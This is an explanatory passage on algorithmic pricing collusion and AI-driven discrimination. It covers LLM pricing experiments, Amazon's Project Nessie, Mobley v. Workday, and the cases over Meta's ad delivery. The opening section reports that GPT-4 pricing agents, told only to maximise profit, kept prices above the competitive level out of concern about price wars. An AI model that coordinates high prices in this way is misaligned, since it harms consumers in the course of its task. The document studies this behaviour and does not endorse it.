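A language model does not need long training on a particular market, so the main practical objection to Calvano's programs does not apply to it. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that they presented their paper as the first experimental study of collusion by language models.

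The researchers gave each model written instructions to set prices for a seller and maximise its long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion. In every round the model received past prices, sales and profits, along with its own earlier notes. With GPT-4, a 2023 model, prices settled above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds.

Seemingly minor differences in the wording of the instructions affected how high the models set prices. One version told the model not to do anything that would undermine profitability. Another encouraged it to experiment and reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both versions led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones. The researchers also studied the models' notes and found that concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices.

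A judge can read an instruction in plain English without an expert, but "do not undermine profitability" is weak evidence of intent on its own, because any business might say it to an employee. Its value as evidence would depend on how the owner came to choose it. The wording is evidence of purpose if her records show that she tried six versions, saw that one of them stopped the discounting, and kept it for that reason, but it is evidence of very little if she copied it from the vendor's manual. The models' notes about price wars help explain what the program did, but they are harder to use as evidence of the owner's purpose, because she may never have read them.

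It is unclear whether these results would hold in a real market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies test identical or nearly identical programs in very simple markets, whereas real firms use different models, private instructions and different data, and update their prices at different speeds. It examines which of these differences would break up the coordination. This objection is strong against experiments in which a model plays against a copy of itself, but it would be weaker in an industry where most sellers rent the same few models and give them similar instructions.

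### High prices without threats

So far, the sign of collusion has been a costly response to a price cut. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can approach the monopoly level even when neither program contains anything like a threat. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) discusses the problem this creates for regulators, who traditionally look for explicit collusion.

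The result concerns programs with a "no-regret" guarantee, meaning that over time they do about as well as if they had picked the single best price in hindsight, given what the rival actually charged. If one seller uses such a program and another then looks for a profitable way to price against it, high prices follow, even though the guarantee is a sensible thing to want and does not sound collusive. The second seller does not have to respond to the first seller's prices at all.

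An invented example shows how this can happen. Ana and Ben sell the same widget, which costs them nothing to make, and every customer buys from whoever is cheaper. Ordinary competition would push the price almost to zero. Ana uses a no-regret program. Ben tosses a coin each morning and charges $10 for heads and $4.50 for tails. After trying various prices, Ana's program settles on $9.99. That price wins customers only on Ben's $10 days, but it still brings in an average of about $5 a day per customer, more than she would earn by charging $4.49 and winning them every day. Customers then pay $9.99 on half of the days and $4.50 on the others, or about $7.25 on average. Ben earns an average of $2.25 a day per customer, much more than he would under ordinary competition.

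If an investigator tests Ana's program by forcing it to charge $4.49 for a day, Ben tosses his coin the next morning as usual. If the investigator forces Ben to cut his price for a day, Ana's program barely changes, because one day has little effect on a long record. Neither seller punishes the other's price cut, so both pass the test, even though their customers are paying far more than they would under competition.

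Ben could earn more for a while by charging $9.98 every day, but Ana's program would gradually learn to undercut him and the price would collapse. A seller who lowers her price because a rival has become cheaper is just competing, and a test that treated this as a threat would also catch most of the honest price matching in the economy.

This weakens any legal test that treats punishment as the sign of collusion. If a program responds to a price cut with a price war and then returns to high prices, that is still some evidence of collusion, but the absence of such a response doesn't rule out collusion. *Learning to Charge More* reaches the same conclusion about its locked-in prices, which also persist without punishment.

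### Amazon's Nessie

Nobody in the experiments set out to raise prices by influencing a rival, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says that Amazon did so with a program it called Project Nessie. The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, mainly over rules that allegedly penalise sellers who offer lower prices on other sites. The Nessie claim is separate and includes no allegation that Amazon agreed on prices with anyone.

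According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon began testing in the early 2010s whether other online stores' pricing programs copied its prices, and found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price". It then built Nessie, which predicted how likely the cheapest rival for a product was to follow if Amazon raised its price. When the rival was likely to follow, Amazon raised the price, and kept it there if the rival did.

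The FTC alleges that Nessie's "sole purpose" was to raise prices by getting other stores to raise theirs. That phrase is the FTC's own, so it proves nothing, but the complaint offers several kinds of evidence for it:

- **The design:** Nessie selected products by the predicted chance that a rival would follow. Amazon allegedly thought the risk of being more expensive for a while was worth taking if rivals followed at least 20% of the time.
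- **The results:** Amazon's own estimates put the extra profit at more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018, and the products were already profitable. In 2017 it allegedly widened Nessie's use to help close a projected $450 million profit shortfall.
- **The pauses:** Amazon switched Nessie off around Prime Day and the winter holidays because of "increased media focus and customer traffic". In January 2017 it ran Nessie on twice as many products as before the holidays, to recover the lost profit.
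- **The executives' words:** In January 2022, more than two years after Amazon had paused the program, the head of its stores business asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie, perhaps with some new targeting logic".

The 20% threshold does not make the alleged purpose less plausible, just as the long odds did not excuse Ashton's assassin. The pauses are more ambiguous. They suggest that Amazon expected shoppers to object to the higher prices, but a shop can have lawful reasons for not wanting to be seen raising prices at Christmas.

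Amazon's spokesman, Tim Doyle, replied that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" an old tool that the company had stopped using years earlier (Fortune, 2023). He said Nessie was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from producing "unusual outcomes where prices became so low that they were unsustainable" (Insurance Journal, 2023). This can happen if two programs keep matching each other's cuts, which can push the price of a toaster below its cost without anyone intending it. A firm trying to end such a spiral would also want to know whether its rival would match a price increase.

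Looking at the products Nessie repriced can distinguish Amazon's account from the FTC's. If Amazon is right, Nessie should mostly have raised prices that had fallen close to cost or below it. That explanation doesn't fit if the products were already profitable, as the FTC says, and it fits even less well with Amazon using Nessie to close a gap in its results.

The FTC brought the claim under section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and reaches further than the Sherman Act. Amazon objected in its reply brief that no court had ever applied section 5 to conduct that was lawful under the Sherman Act without the FTC having ruled on it first (Amazon, 2024). JD Supra's *Judge Cuts Unrevealed Slice of FTC's Amazon Case, But a Lot Remains* recounts another objection, that the FTC contradicted itself by attacking Amazon in one part of the case for matching rivals' lowest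 prices too often and in another for not matching them often enough. The contradiction is weaker than it sounds, because both practices could push prices up. A firm that matches every cut gives its rivals little reason to cut, and a firm that leads increases gives them a chance to follow.

The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024) let the FTC's claim proceed. Judge John Chun took his test from *Ethyl*, a 1984 appeals court decision about makers of petrol additives whose prices moved in parallel without any agreement. Under *Ethyl*, such conduct is unfair only if there is some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent legitimate business reason. Chun held that the FTC had to allege evidence of anticompetitive intent or purpose, and that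 it had done so.

The allegations he relied on are mostly about knowledge. Amazon had allegedly learned from its tests that rivals often matched its increases, realised that it could safely raise prices on the products they matched, and did so. Knowing that rivals will follow is different from acting in order to make them follow, a distinction drawn in *Feeney* for discrimination law. But Nessie allegedly picked products because rivals were likely to follow, which is strong but not conclusive evidence of purpose. Amazon would have had less reason to choose products this way if the rivals' response had been a side effect.

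A petrol station owner who raises her price because she knows the station across the road always copies her does much the same thing as what Amazon allegedly did with Nessie, but without a program, and she does not violate the Sherman Act. Judge Chun did not explain how different Amazon's conduct must be from hers to be unlawful, and he did not have to at the pleading stage. He also declined to weigh Amazon's justifications for its other practices at that stage, so Amazon can still offer its explanation for Nessie at trial. The FTC's claim survived even though Amazon had stopped using Nessie, because the FTC alleged that Amazon could easily turn the program back on and had considered doing so.

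In March 2025 Chun permanently dismissed New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's consumer-law claims over Nessie. He found that the project was not unconscionable and that keeping it secret was not deceptive, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. The FTC's own claim is due for trial on 29 March 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025). Amazon and the FTC have since argued over whether the trial can start then, because the date clashes with a California case (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). Chun will decide the case without a jury, according to Rhodes's *Price Fixing* (2026). No court has yet ruled on whether Nessie did what the FTC alleges or why Amazon built it.

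### Banning or auditing the pricing method

Even if the FTC wins, section 5 as Chun read it will apply only to firms with a provable anticompetitive purpose. An owner whose program learned by itself to keep prices high would probably not be liable. Some economists would therefore stop looking for an agreement or a purpose and instead regulate the way programs set prices.

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain pricing algorithms outright. He defines collusion by the strategy sellers use, which is a system of rewards and punishments that keeps prices up. Investigators can't inspect a manager's strategy directly, but they could inspect a program's by reading its code or by feeding it invented market data and recording the prices it sets. Researchers would first have to use simulations to find out which features of a program produce high prices,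 so that the ban did not also remove features that help customers.

Ana's program and Ben's coin are a problem for this proposal because neither contains a punishment to prohibit. Learned strategies are also hard to read. Calvano and colleagues had all of their programs' scores but could not describe a typical strategy, because the responses varied from session to session. A language model has no such table of scores to examine. A badly drafted ban could also make firms slower to lower their prices, since competition consists largely of responding to rivals' cuts.

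Jason Hartline and co-authors proposed an audit that needs only data. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains its standard, called swap regret. For each price a seller used, the auditor takes the days on which the seller charged it and checks whether some other price would have earned more on those days, given what rivals actually charged. A seller that was competing should have few such missed opportunities. The audit examines one seller at a time, and developers can easily build ordinary learning programs that pass it.

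Ben fails the audit because he sold nothing on the days he charged $10, when he could have won every customer by charging $9.98. Ana passes, which seems right, since she was only responding to Ben's prices in the most profitable way. But this means a seller can pass while charging $9.99 for something that costs nothing, so an auditor who checked only Ana would miss the problem.

The auditor would have to estimate what the seller would have earned at prices it never charged, which takes a lot of data when the customers are real. A seller whose program was merely incompetent would also fail the audit. The most serious objection is that the audit takes rivals' prices as given. The petrol station owner who keeps her price up because she expects the station across the road to match any cut would fail, even though her expectation may be correct and the law has long allowed her to act on it. A legislature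 that adopted the audit would have to decide whether programs should face a stricter rule than people or whether the existing rule has always been too lenient.

One argument for a stricter rule is that high prices harm customers however a program arrives at them, a view that *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* quotes from other researchers. Taken to its conclusion, though, this argument would have regulators deciding the right price. A milder rule would require proof of fault only for fines, such as the one the CMA imposed on Trod. Without proving fault, a regulator could tell an owner to change a program that fails the audit. It would fine only owners who kept running the program after seeing the result.

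## Screening job applicants: Mobley v. Workday

American employment law already allows discrimination claims without proof of intent, under a rule called disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, is using this rule to sue Workday, whose software helps employers collect and screen applications. He also accused Workday of discriminating on purpose, but a judge dismissed that claim in 2024. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software puts anyone at a disadvantage.

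### One applicant and a hundred rejections

Judge Rita Lin summarised Mobley's allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and experience in finance, IT support and customer service. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and all of them had turned him down. One job had much the same requirements as the work he was already doing for that company as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

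Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features the case now concerns. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new opening. A poor score can matter even if the software never rejects anyone. A recruiter with 800 applications might open only those that Spotlight graded A, and the other applicants would lose their chance without anyone deciding against them.

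### Why the intent claim failed

Workday argued that Mobley had never told it his race or age. Lin accepted that its tools could plausibly have inferred both from proxies, which are features correlated with a protected trait. Mobley's CV named Morehouse and gave 1995 as his graduation year. She also accepted that he was plausibly qualified for the jobs.

Lin dismissed the claim because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to reject Black or older applicants. His lawyers argued that Workday knew of the tools' discriminatory effects, but Lin held that knowledge is not enough under Ninth Circuit precedent. *Feeney* similarly distinguished acting "because of" a harm from acting "in spite of" it. Mobley may ask to revive the claim if discovery produces evidence of intent.

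That evidence would probably have to show how a proxy got into the software. Lin cited *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1993 that an employer motivated by some feature other than age has not intentionally discriminated by age. The Court left room for a claim against an employer that picks the feature to single out older workers. An engineer's email proposing to use graduation years because the lawyers had made her remove birth dates would be strong evidence of purpose. There would be no such email if a program had found the pattern in past hiring data, even though it might rank people the same way.

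Intent was much easier to infer in *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal employment regulator, sued iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC's complaint, the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and the software had turned away more than 200 qualified Americans. One applicant allegedly applied twice with the same details except for her birth date, and got an interview only when she gave the more recent date.

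Someone would have had to choose the two round-numbered age limits, one for each sex, because a program would not arrive at them by learning from data. It is hard to think of a reason for that choice other than age. The paired applications are also better evidence of cause than anything Mobley has alleged, because only one thing changed between them. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court tested the EEOC's account.

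### Why the disparate impact claim survived

A plaintiff who alleges disparate impact must identify a specific practice, show a significant disparity between groups and show that the practice caused the disparity. Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged all three. The practice was the use of Workday's tools to screen applicants. Customers could set the tools up differently, but rejections from so many employers in different industries suggested that the tools shared a discriminatory component.

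Lin assessed the disparity by comparing Mobley's record to one employer rejecting a hundred qualified applicants like him. She found the causal link plausible because of the number and timing of his rejections and his allegation that the tools had learned from biased data.

Her comparison favors Mobley because a hundred applicants would send a hundred different CVs, whereas he presumably sent much the same one each time, so any weakness in it would have counted against him everywhere. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports figures that the plaintiffs attribute to a Workday witness. Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. As a rough estimate, if each of Mobley's applications had independently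 had that chance of success, his chance of getting no offers from 100 applications would have been about 1 in 2,700. But if he applied for popular jobs, each with a 1% chance of an offer, the chance of getting none rises to 37%.

The 1:50 a.m. rejection is good evidence that software sent it, but not of why Mobley was rejected. The employer might have set the software to reject anyone who lacked a particular licence, for example. Mobley did not have to rule out that possibility at the pleading stage.

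### Selection rates and the four-fifths guideline

To win, the plaintiffs will need to compare groups of applicants. The usual starting point is the four-fifths guideline in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies issued in 1978. An employer calculates the share of each racial, ethnic or sex group that passed a selection step. If one group's rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies have generally treated the gap as evidence of disparate impact.

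Suppose a company uses a program to screen applicants for two jobs:

| Job | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 250 of 500 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Accounting | 50 of 500 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| Both jobs | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

Overall, the women's rate is 20/30, or 67%, of the men's, which is well below four-fifths. Yet within each job, the program passed men and women at the same rate. The overall gap arises because most of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. A class covering thousands of jobs at hundreds of employers could have this problem on a much larger scale, and pooling the figures could hide a real gap as easily as create a false one.

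The ratio is also unreliable in small groups. If three of ten men and two of ten women pass, the ratio is again 67%, but if one more woman passed, the rates would be equal.

The ratio is an even worse guide to intent. A manager who deliberately told the program to reject one in ten of the women it would otherwise have passed could produce a ratio of 90%, well above the 80% threshold. A program that had learned from an unrepresentative set of past hires could produce a ratio of 60% without anyone intending to discriminate. The Uniform Guidelines don't cover age discrimination, so their threshold doesn't apply to applicants over forty, although a statistician can calculate the same ratio for them.

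Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports an audit of the grades that Spotlight gave to people who applied to work at Workday itself. Secretariat, an outside firm, conducted the audit and found no evidence of disparate impact. It examined six months of applications to jobs in the New York City area, covering only the five job profiles with the most applicants and excluding anyone who had not stated their gender or race. The audit is useful evidence about those five profiles, but Workday warns that results may differ for other employers, so it is weak evidence about Mobley's hundred rejections.

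### Workday as the employers' agent

Federal discrimination statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday says it is only a software vendor. Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants.

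Lin said that if an employer sorted applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and filtered out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because its software took no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin saw no reason to treat delegation to software differently from delegation to a person.

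Her ruling also addresses whose state of mind counts. At the hearing, she asked about a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers without telling them. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination. Treating the vendor as the employer's agent means that it can be held liable.

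But Lin decided only that Mobley had plausibly alleged delegation. Workday can still show that its customers kept the decisions for themselves.

*Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a Massachusetts case about housing, raised a similar issue. SafeRent sold landlords scores meant to predict whether a tenant would be reliable. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, was turned down for a flat after receiving a low score. She and others alleged that SafeRent put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by relying on credit history and ignoring the fact that vouchers pay much of the rent. In 2023 a federal judge let their disparate impact claim proceed even though landlords, not SafeRent, made the final decisions. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting fault and accepted limits on scoring people with vouchers.

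### The claims grow

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age claim. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, people must opt in to a "collective action" like this one. Mobley had to meet only a low bar at this first step, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Lin found that the main question, whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on applicants over forty, was common to all the applicants. When Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

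In July 2025 Lin added applicants screened with features from HiredScore, which Workday had acquired the year before, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Workday said that these features used different algorithms, but she left that argument for a later stage.

The plaintiffs' lawyers were slow to gather evidence. In January 2026, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* that they appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel". They had received a list of Workday's customers three months earlier but had not subpoenaed any of them, even though the customers hold most of the data on applicants and what happened to them.

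On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age statute. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants can't, as HR Dive (2026) noted. If the Ninth Circuit sides with those courts, the federal age claim will fail however strong the evidence is.

Lin also dismissed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint did not explain how the software could have detected either condition. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing doubted that the software could detect them, but expected the underlying theory to succeed on different facts. Hughes then alleged that the tools could detect gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery.

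In June, Lin let that claim go ahead. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, her reasons were largely procedural, since the new allegations were within the permission she had given Hughes to amend. An employment gap is a crude proxy for illness because people also stop work to raise children or because they lose their jobs, so it would be hard to infer that anyone used gaps to find sick applicants. A disparate impact claim does not need that inference, but Hughes will have to show that the tools penalised gaps and that this fell more heavily on people with disabilities.

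The same ruling let applicants outside California sue under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its headquarters there. California law also makes Workday directly liable for its own part in screening, so the plaintiffs don't first have to prove that a customer broke the law. Lin rejected two late additions: a claim of bias against Asian American applicants and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff.

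### Privileged bias tests

Workday says that it rigorously tests its products for bias. The results would probably be the best evidence of what it knew, but the plaintiffs will not see them because Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on 29 May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were meant to inform legal advice, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Beeler also held that Workday did not give up the privilege by mentioning the tests' existence in an "AI Fact Sheet".

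Maatman and colleagues conclude that employers should put lawyers in charge of bias testing. If a test then shows that a company's software rejects more women, the company can keep the finding confidential. But it generally can't rely on a test in court while refusing to show it to the other side. The ruling also closes off one of the plaintiffs' few ways to revive the intent claim. If an internal test had compared two equally accurate versions of a tool, and Workday had chosen the one that rejected more of the older applicants, a jury might well infer purpose from the choice.

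The privilege does not stop the plaintiffs from running their own tests, but they need data. Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because the company had no right to demand them from the customers. Meanwhile, some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the records from Workday.

Beeler did order Workday to produce its EEO-1 reports and records from the federal office that oversees government contractors. Workday screens its own applicants with the same tools, so she thought these documents were relevant to what the company knew about disparities. An EEO-1 report counts a company's employees by job category, race and sex. It can show that few Black people work in a department, but not how many applied or what score the software gave them. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the reports.

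### Workday's case

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes of applicants alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny summarised its main arguments:

- **Who decides:** Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Each customer switches on the features it wants and configures them, and its recruiters decide whom to reject. Whether Workday acted as an agent would therefore have to be decided job by job.
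- **Different products:** two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, so there is no single system to put on trial.
- **Who was scored:** members of the collective must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by the AI features. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority.
- **Cause:** the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
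- **Outcomes:** the plaintiffs described the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The argument about who was scored is the most damaging to the collective. Software cannot have harmed an applicant whose employer never turned it on, and fewer than a fifth of the employers in the last comparison had turned it on. The comparison of outcomes is less persuasive than it looks, because people join a lawsuit about rejection after employers reject them, and their accounts would be similar whether or not the software had any effect. A fair comparison would include all applicants and test whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants was wider at employers that used the features.

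The missing ages make that difficult, though the plaintiffs might be able to estimate them from graduation years, as they say the software could. The expert's silence on causation is harder to fix. Without evidence that the tools caused a disparity, the disparate impact claim fails too, and a plausible account of biased training data will no longer be enough.

Workday's argument about who decides depends on how recruiters use the scores. Recruiters who read every application and treat the score as one consideration have delegated little, but if they never open an application graded D, Spotlight has in effect rejected it, whatever the contract's terms on human control. Recruiters' practices could differ from one employer to the next, which helps Workday resist a single nationwide case.

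Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Many would probably give up, and those who continued would still need data about thousands of other applicants, because a single rejection is not enough to show disparate impact.

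### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has changed its position during the case. In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley and cited its own guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact when they enforce civil rights law. The EEOC's enforcement plan now prioritizes disparate treatment, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*.

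The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion, which limits disparate impact to practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, also proposed stricter rules of proof. Knappenberger reports that the opinion would presume hiring practices to be job-related and accept any that are rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to meet a "robust causality requirement" and identify an alternative that works equally well. According to Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the EEOC and other agencies replied that the opinion contradicts Supreme Court decisions and relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

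If courts adopted the opinion, Mobley's race claim under the Civil Rights Act would require him to show that intentional discrimination was likely. Lin had already dismissed his intent claim because she found no facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate.

The EEOC has also been withdrawing its own rules. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). That month it also sent the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths guideline, to the White House for withdrawal. According to Ogletree Deakins, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November, to take effect in January 2027. Without the Uniform Guidelines, courts could still compare selection rates, but employers would lose an official benchmark.

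Private plaintiffs can still sue, and the Justice Department's opinion is about the Civil Rights Act, not the statutes behind the age and disability claims. States can go further, and Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026. The California statute, which covers race, sex and age, may be the most useful protection for Mobley and his co-plaintiffs. Lin's June ruling lets applicants outside California use it against Workday even if federal disparate impact law narrows.

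## Delivering housing and job adverts: the cases against Meta

The applicants suing Workday knew that the jobs existed, but advertising software can put people at a disadvantage earlier by influencing who sees an advert for a job or a flat. The US government, a California insurance customer and a civil rights group in Washington, D.C., have each accused Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of steering adverts by race, sex or age. Judge Lin dismissed the intent claim against Workday because knowing about a discriminatory effect was not enough to show intent. The government's allegation against Meta was stronger, because it said the company had deliberately fed such traits to its software. No American court has yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

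### Who chooses the audience

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing adverts. The complaint describes three stages at which an advert's audience can become skewed.

At the first stage, the advertiser chooses an audience from categories that Facebook created. Until 2019, a landlord could exclude all women with one button. Facebook also approved housing adverts that excluded "Moms", people interested in wheelchair ramps, and people with what it called an "African American (US)" affinity.

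In the optional second stage, the advertiser uses a tool that Facebook called Lookalike Audience. The advertiser chooses a list of people to give Facebook, such as its 100 best customers, and a learning algorithm finds many more users who resemble them. Facebook decides what data the algorithm can use to judge resemblance. A landlord who submits a list of nearly all-white tenants could get a nearly all-white audience without thinking about race.

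Facebook controls the third stage, delivery. An advertiser's budget rarely covers everyone in the audience, so the software predicts who will respond. Each time a user is about to see an advert, the eligible adverts compete in an automated auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues give the formula in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025):

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

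Suppose a landlord asks for an advert for a flat to be shown to both men and women. The bid is $10 and the advert's quality score is zero. The software estimates that a man has a 2% chance of clicking on it and a woman a 1.5% chance, so the advert is worth 0.20 for him and 0.15 for her. If the best competing advert is worth 0.18 for both of them, this half-point difference in their estimated chances means that he is shown the advert for the flat and she isn't.

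Predictions are only one cause of skew. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes earlier research on adverts for science and engineering jobs. Other advertisers were paying more to reach women, so a limited budget reached more men than women. The software could have made the same prediction for both sexes and still produced a mostly male audience.

### What the experiments found

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues established this kind of skew in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They bought Facebook job adverts with identical targeting and budgets and compared who received them. The audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

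Users' clicks could have caused some of this skew, since the software learns from them. So the researchers also ran adverts with almost transparent pictures, which looked blank to people but could still be read by a computer. Delivery was still skewed, so Facebook's software was predicting who would be interested from the content of the advert itself. The experiment could not show whether the software used sex and race directly or used other data correlated with them.

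More recent audits suggest that the problem is not confined to Facebook. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a state agency advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted its audience to be half male and half female, but between April and November 2024 its adverts went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male. The result is uncertain because Google could not assign a sex to some users. The case is still useful for thinking about intent because the advertiser was trying to avoid the skew.

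### Why the government alleged intent

The government pleaded both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Justice Department said in its announcement that the treatment claim rested on Meta intentionally classifying users by protected traits and designing algorithms that relied on those traits. On this theory, the government could prove its claim by showing that Meta had chosen to sort people by race or sex, without showing that anyone there wanted Black users to miss out on flats.

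The Supreme Court had accepted similar reasoning in *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991). To protect future children, a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead. The Court held that an explicit rule about sex is disparate treatment even if the motive is benign. *Feeney* had a different outcome because the Massachusetts law sorted people by military service, so the plaintiff had to prove that the legislature intended to disadvantage women.

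The complaint alleges that Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that race and sex were among the variables in its delivery algorithms. If that is true, the government had good evidence that Facebook meant the algorithms to have this information. The government would still have had to show that the algorithms used it, because an algorithm with thousands of variables may give sex almost no weight for a particular advert.

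In its own tests, the government placed more than 150 adverts for homes in two neighbouring New York towns, one more than 60% African American and the other more than 90% white. The audience contained equal numbers of Black and white users, who lived near the towns and were similar in income, age and sex. Over more than 80,000 deliveries, adverts for homes in the mostly white town went disproportionately to white users, and those for homes in the mostly Black town to Black users. The complaint calls the difference "substantial" but gives no percentages. Further tests allegedly ruled out users' expressed interest in one of the towns as the explanation.

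The treatment claim was weaker for software that no longer received protected traits as inputs. After settling with civil rights groups in 2019, Facebook removed sex, age and several other variables from the lookalike tool for housing, job and credit adverts. When researchers gave the old tool an all-male list, it produced an audience that was 99% male. The new tool's audience was still more than 95% male, evidently because the algorithm could infer sex from other data.

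The government argued that the discrimination was still intentional, because the traits were "encoded" in the data. But a company that removes a variable and leaves its proxies in place may simply have fixed the problem badly. Proving purpose would have required evidence of why Facebook kept the proxies, as with the graduation years in *Mobley*. A disparate impact claim required no such evidence, so it was safer against the newer software.

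### How the settlement measured the gap

The parties settled on the day the government sued, so no court tested these allegations. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing. It agreed to stop offering the lookalike tool for housing adverts and to build a "variance reduction system" for delivery. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act and equal to about half a minute of its 2021 advertising revenue.

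The system compares the people who could have seen an advert with the people who did see it. For sex, the calculation is:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|E_m - D_m| + |E_w - D_w|\right)$$

*E* is the share of men or women in the eligible audience, and *D* is their share of the advert's showings. Meta weights the eligible audience by how many adverts of any kind each person saw in the previous 30 days. Suppose the men in an audience saw 40,000 adverts in that period and the women saw 60,000. The baseline, *E*, is then 40% for men and 60% for women, even if the audience contains equal numbers of each. If a housing advert appears 1,100 times to men and 900 times to women, men have received 55% of the showings and *V* is 0.15. Meta would have to move 300 showings, 15% of the total, from men to women to match the baseline.

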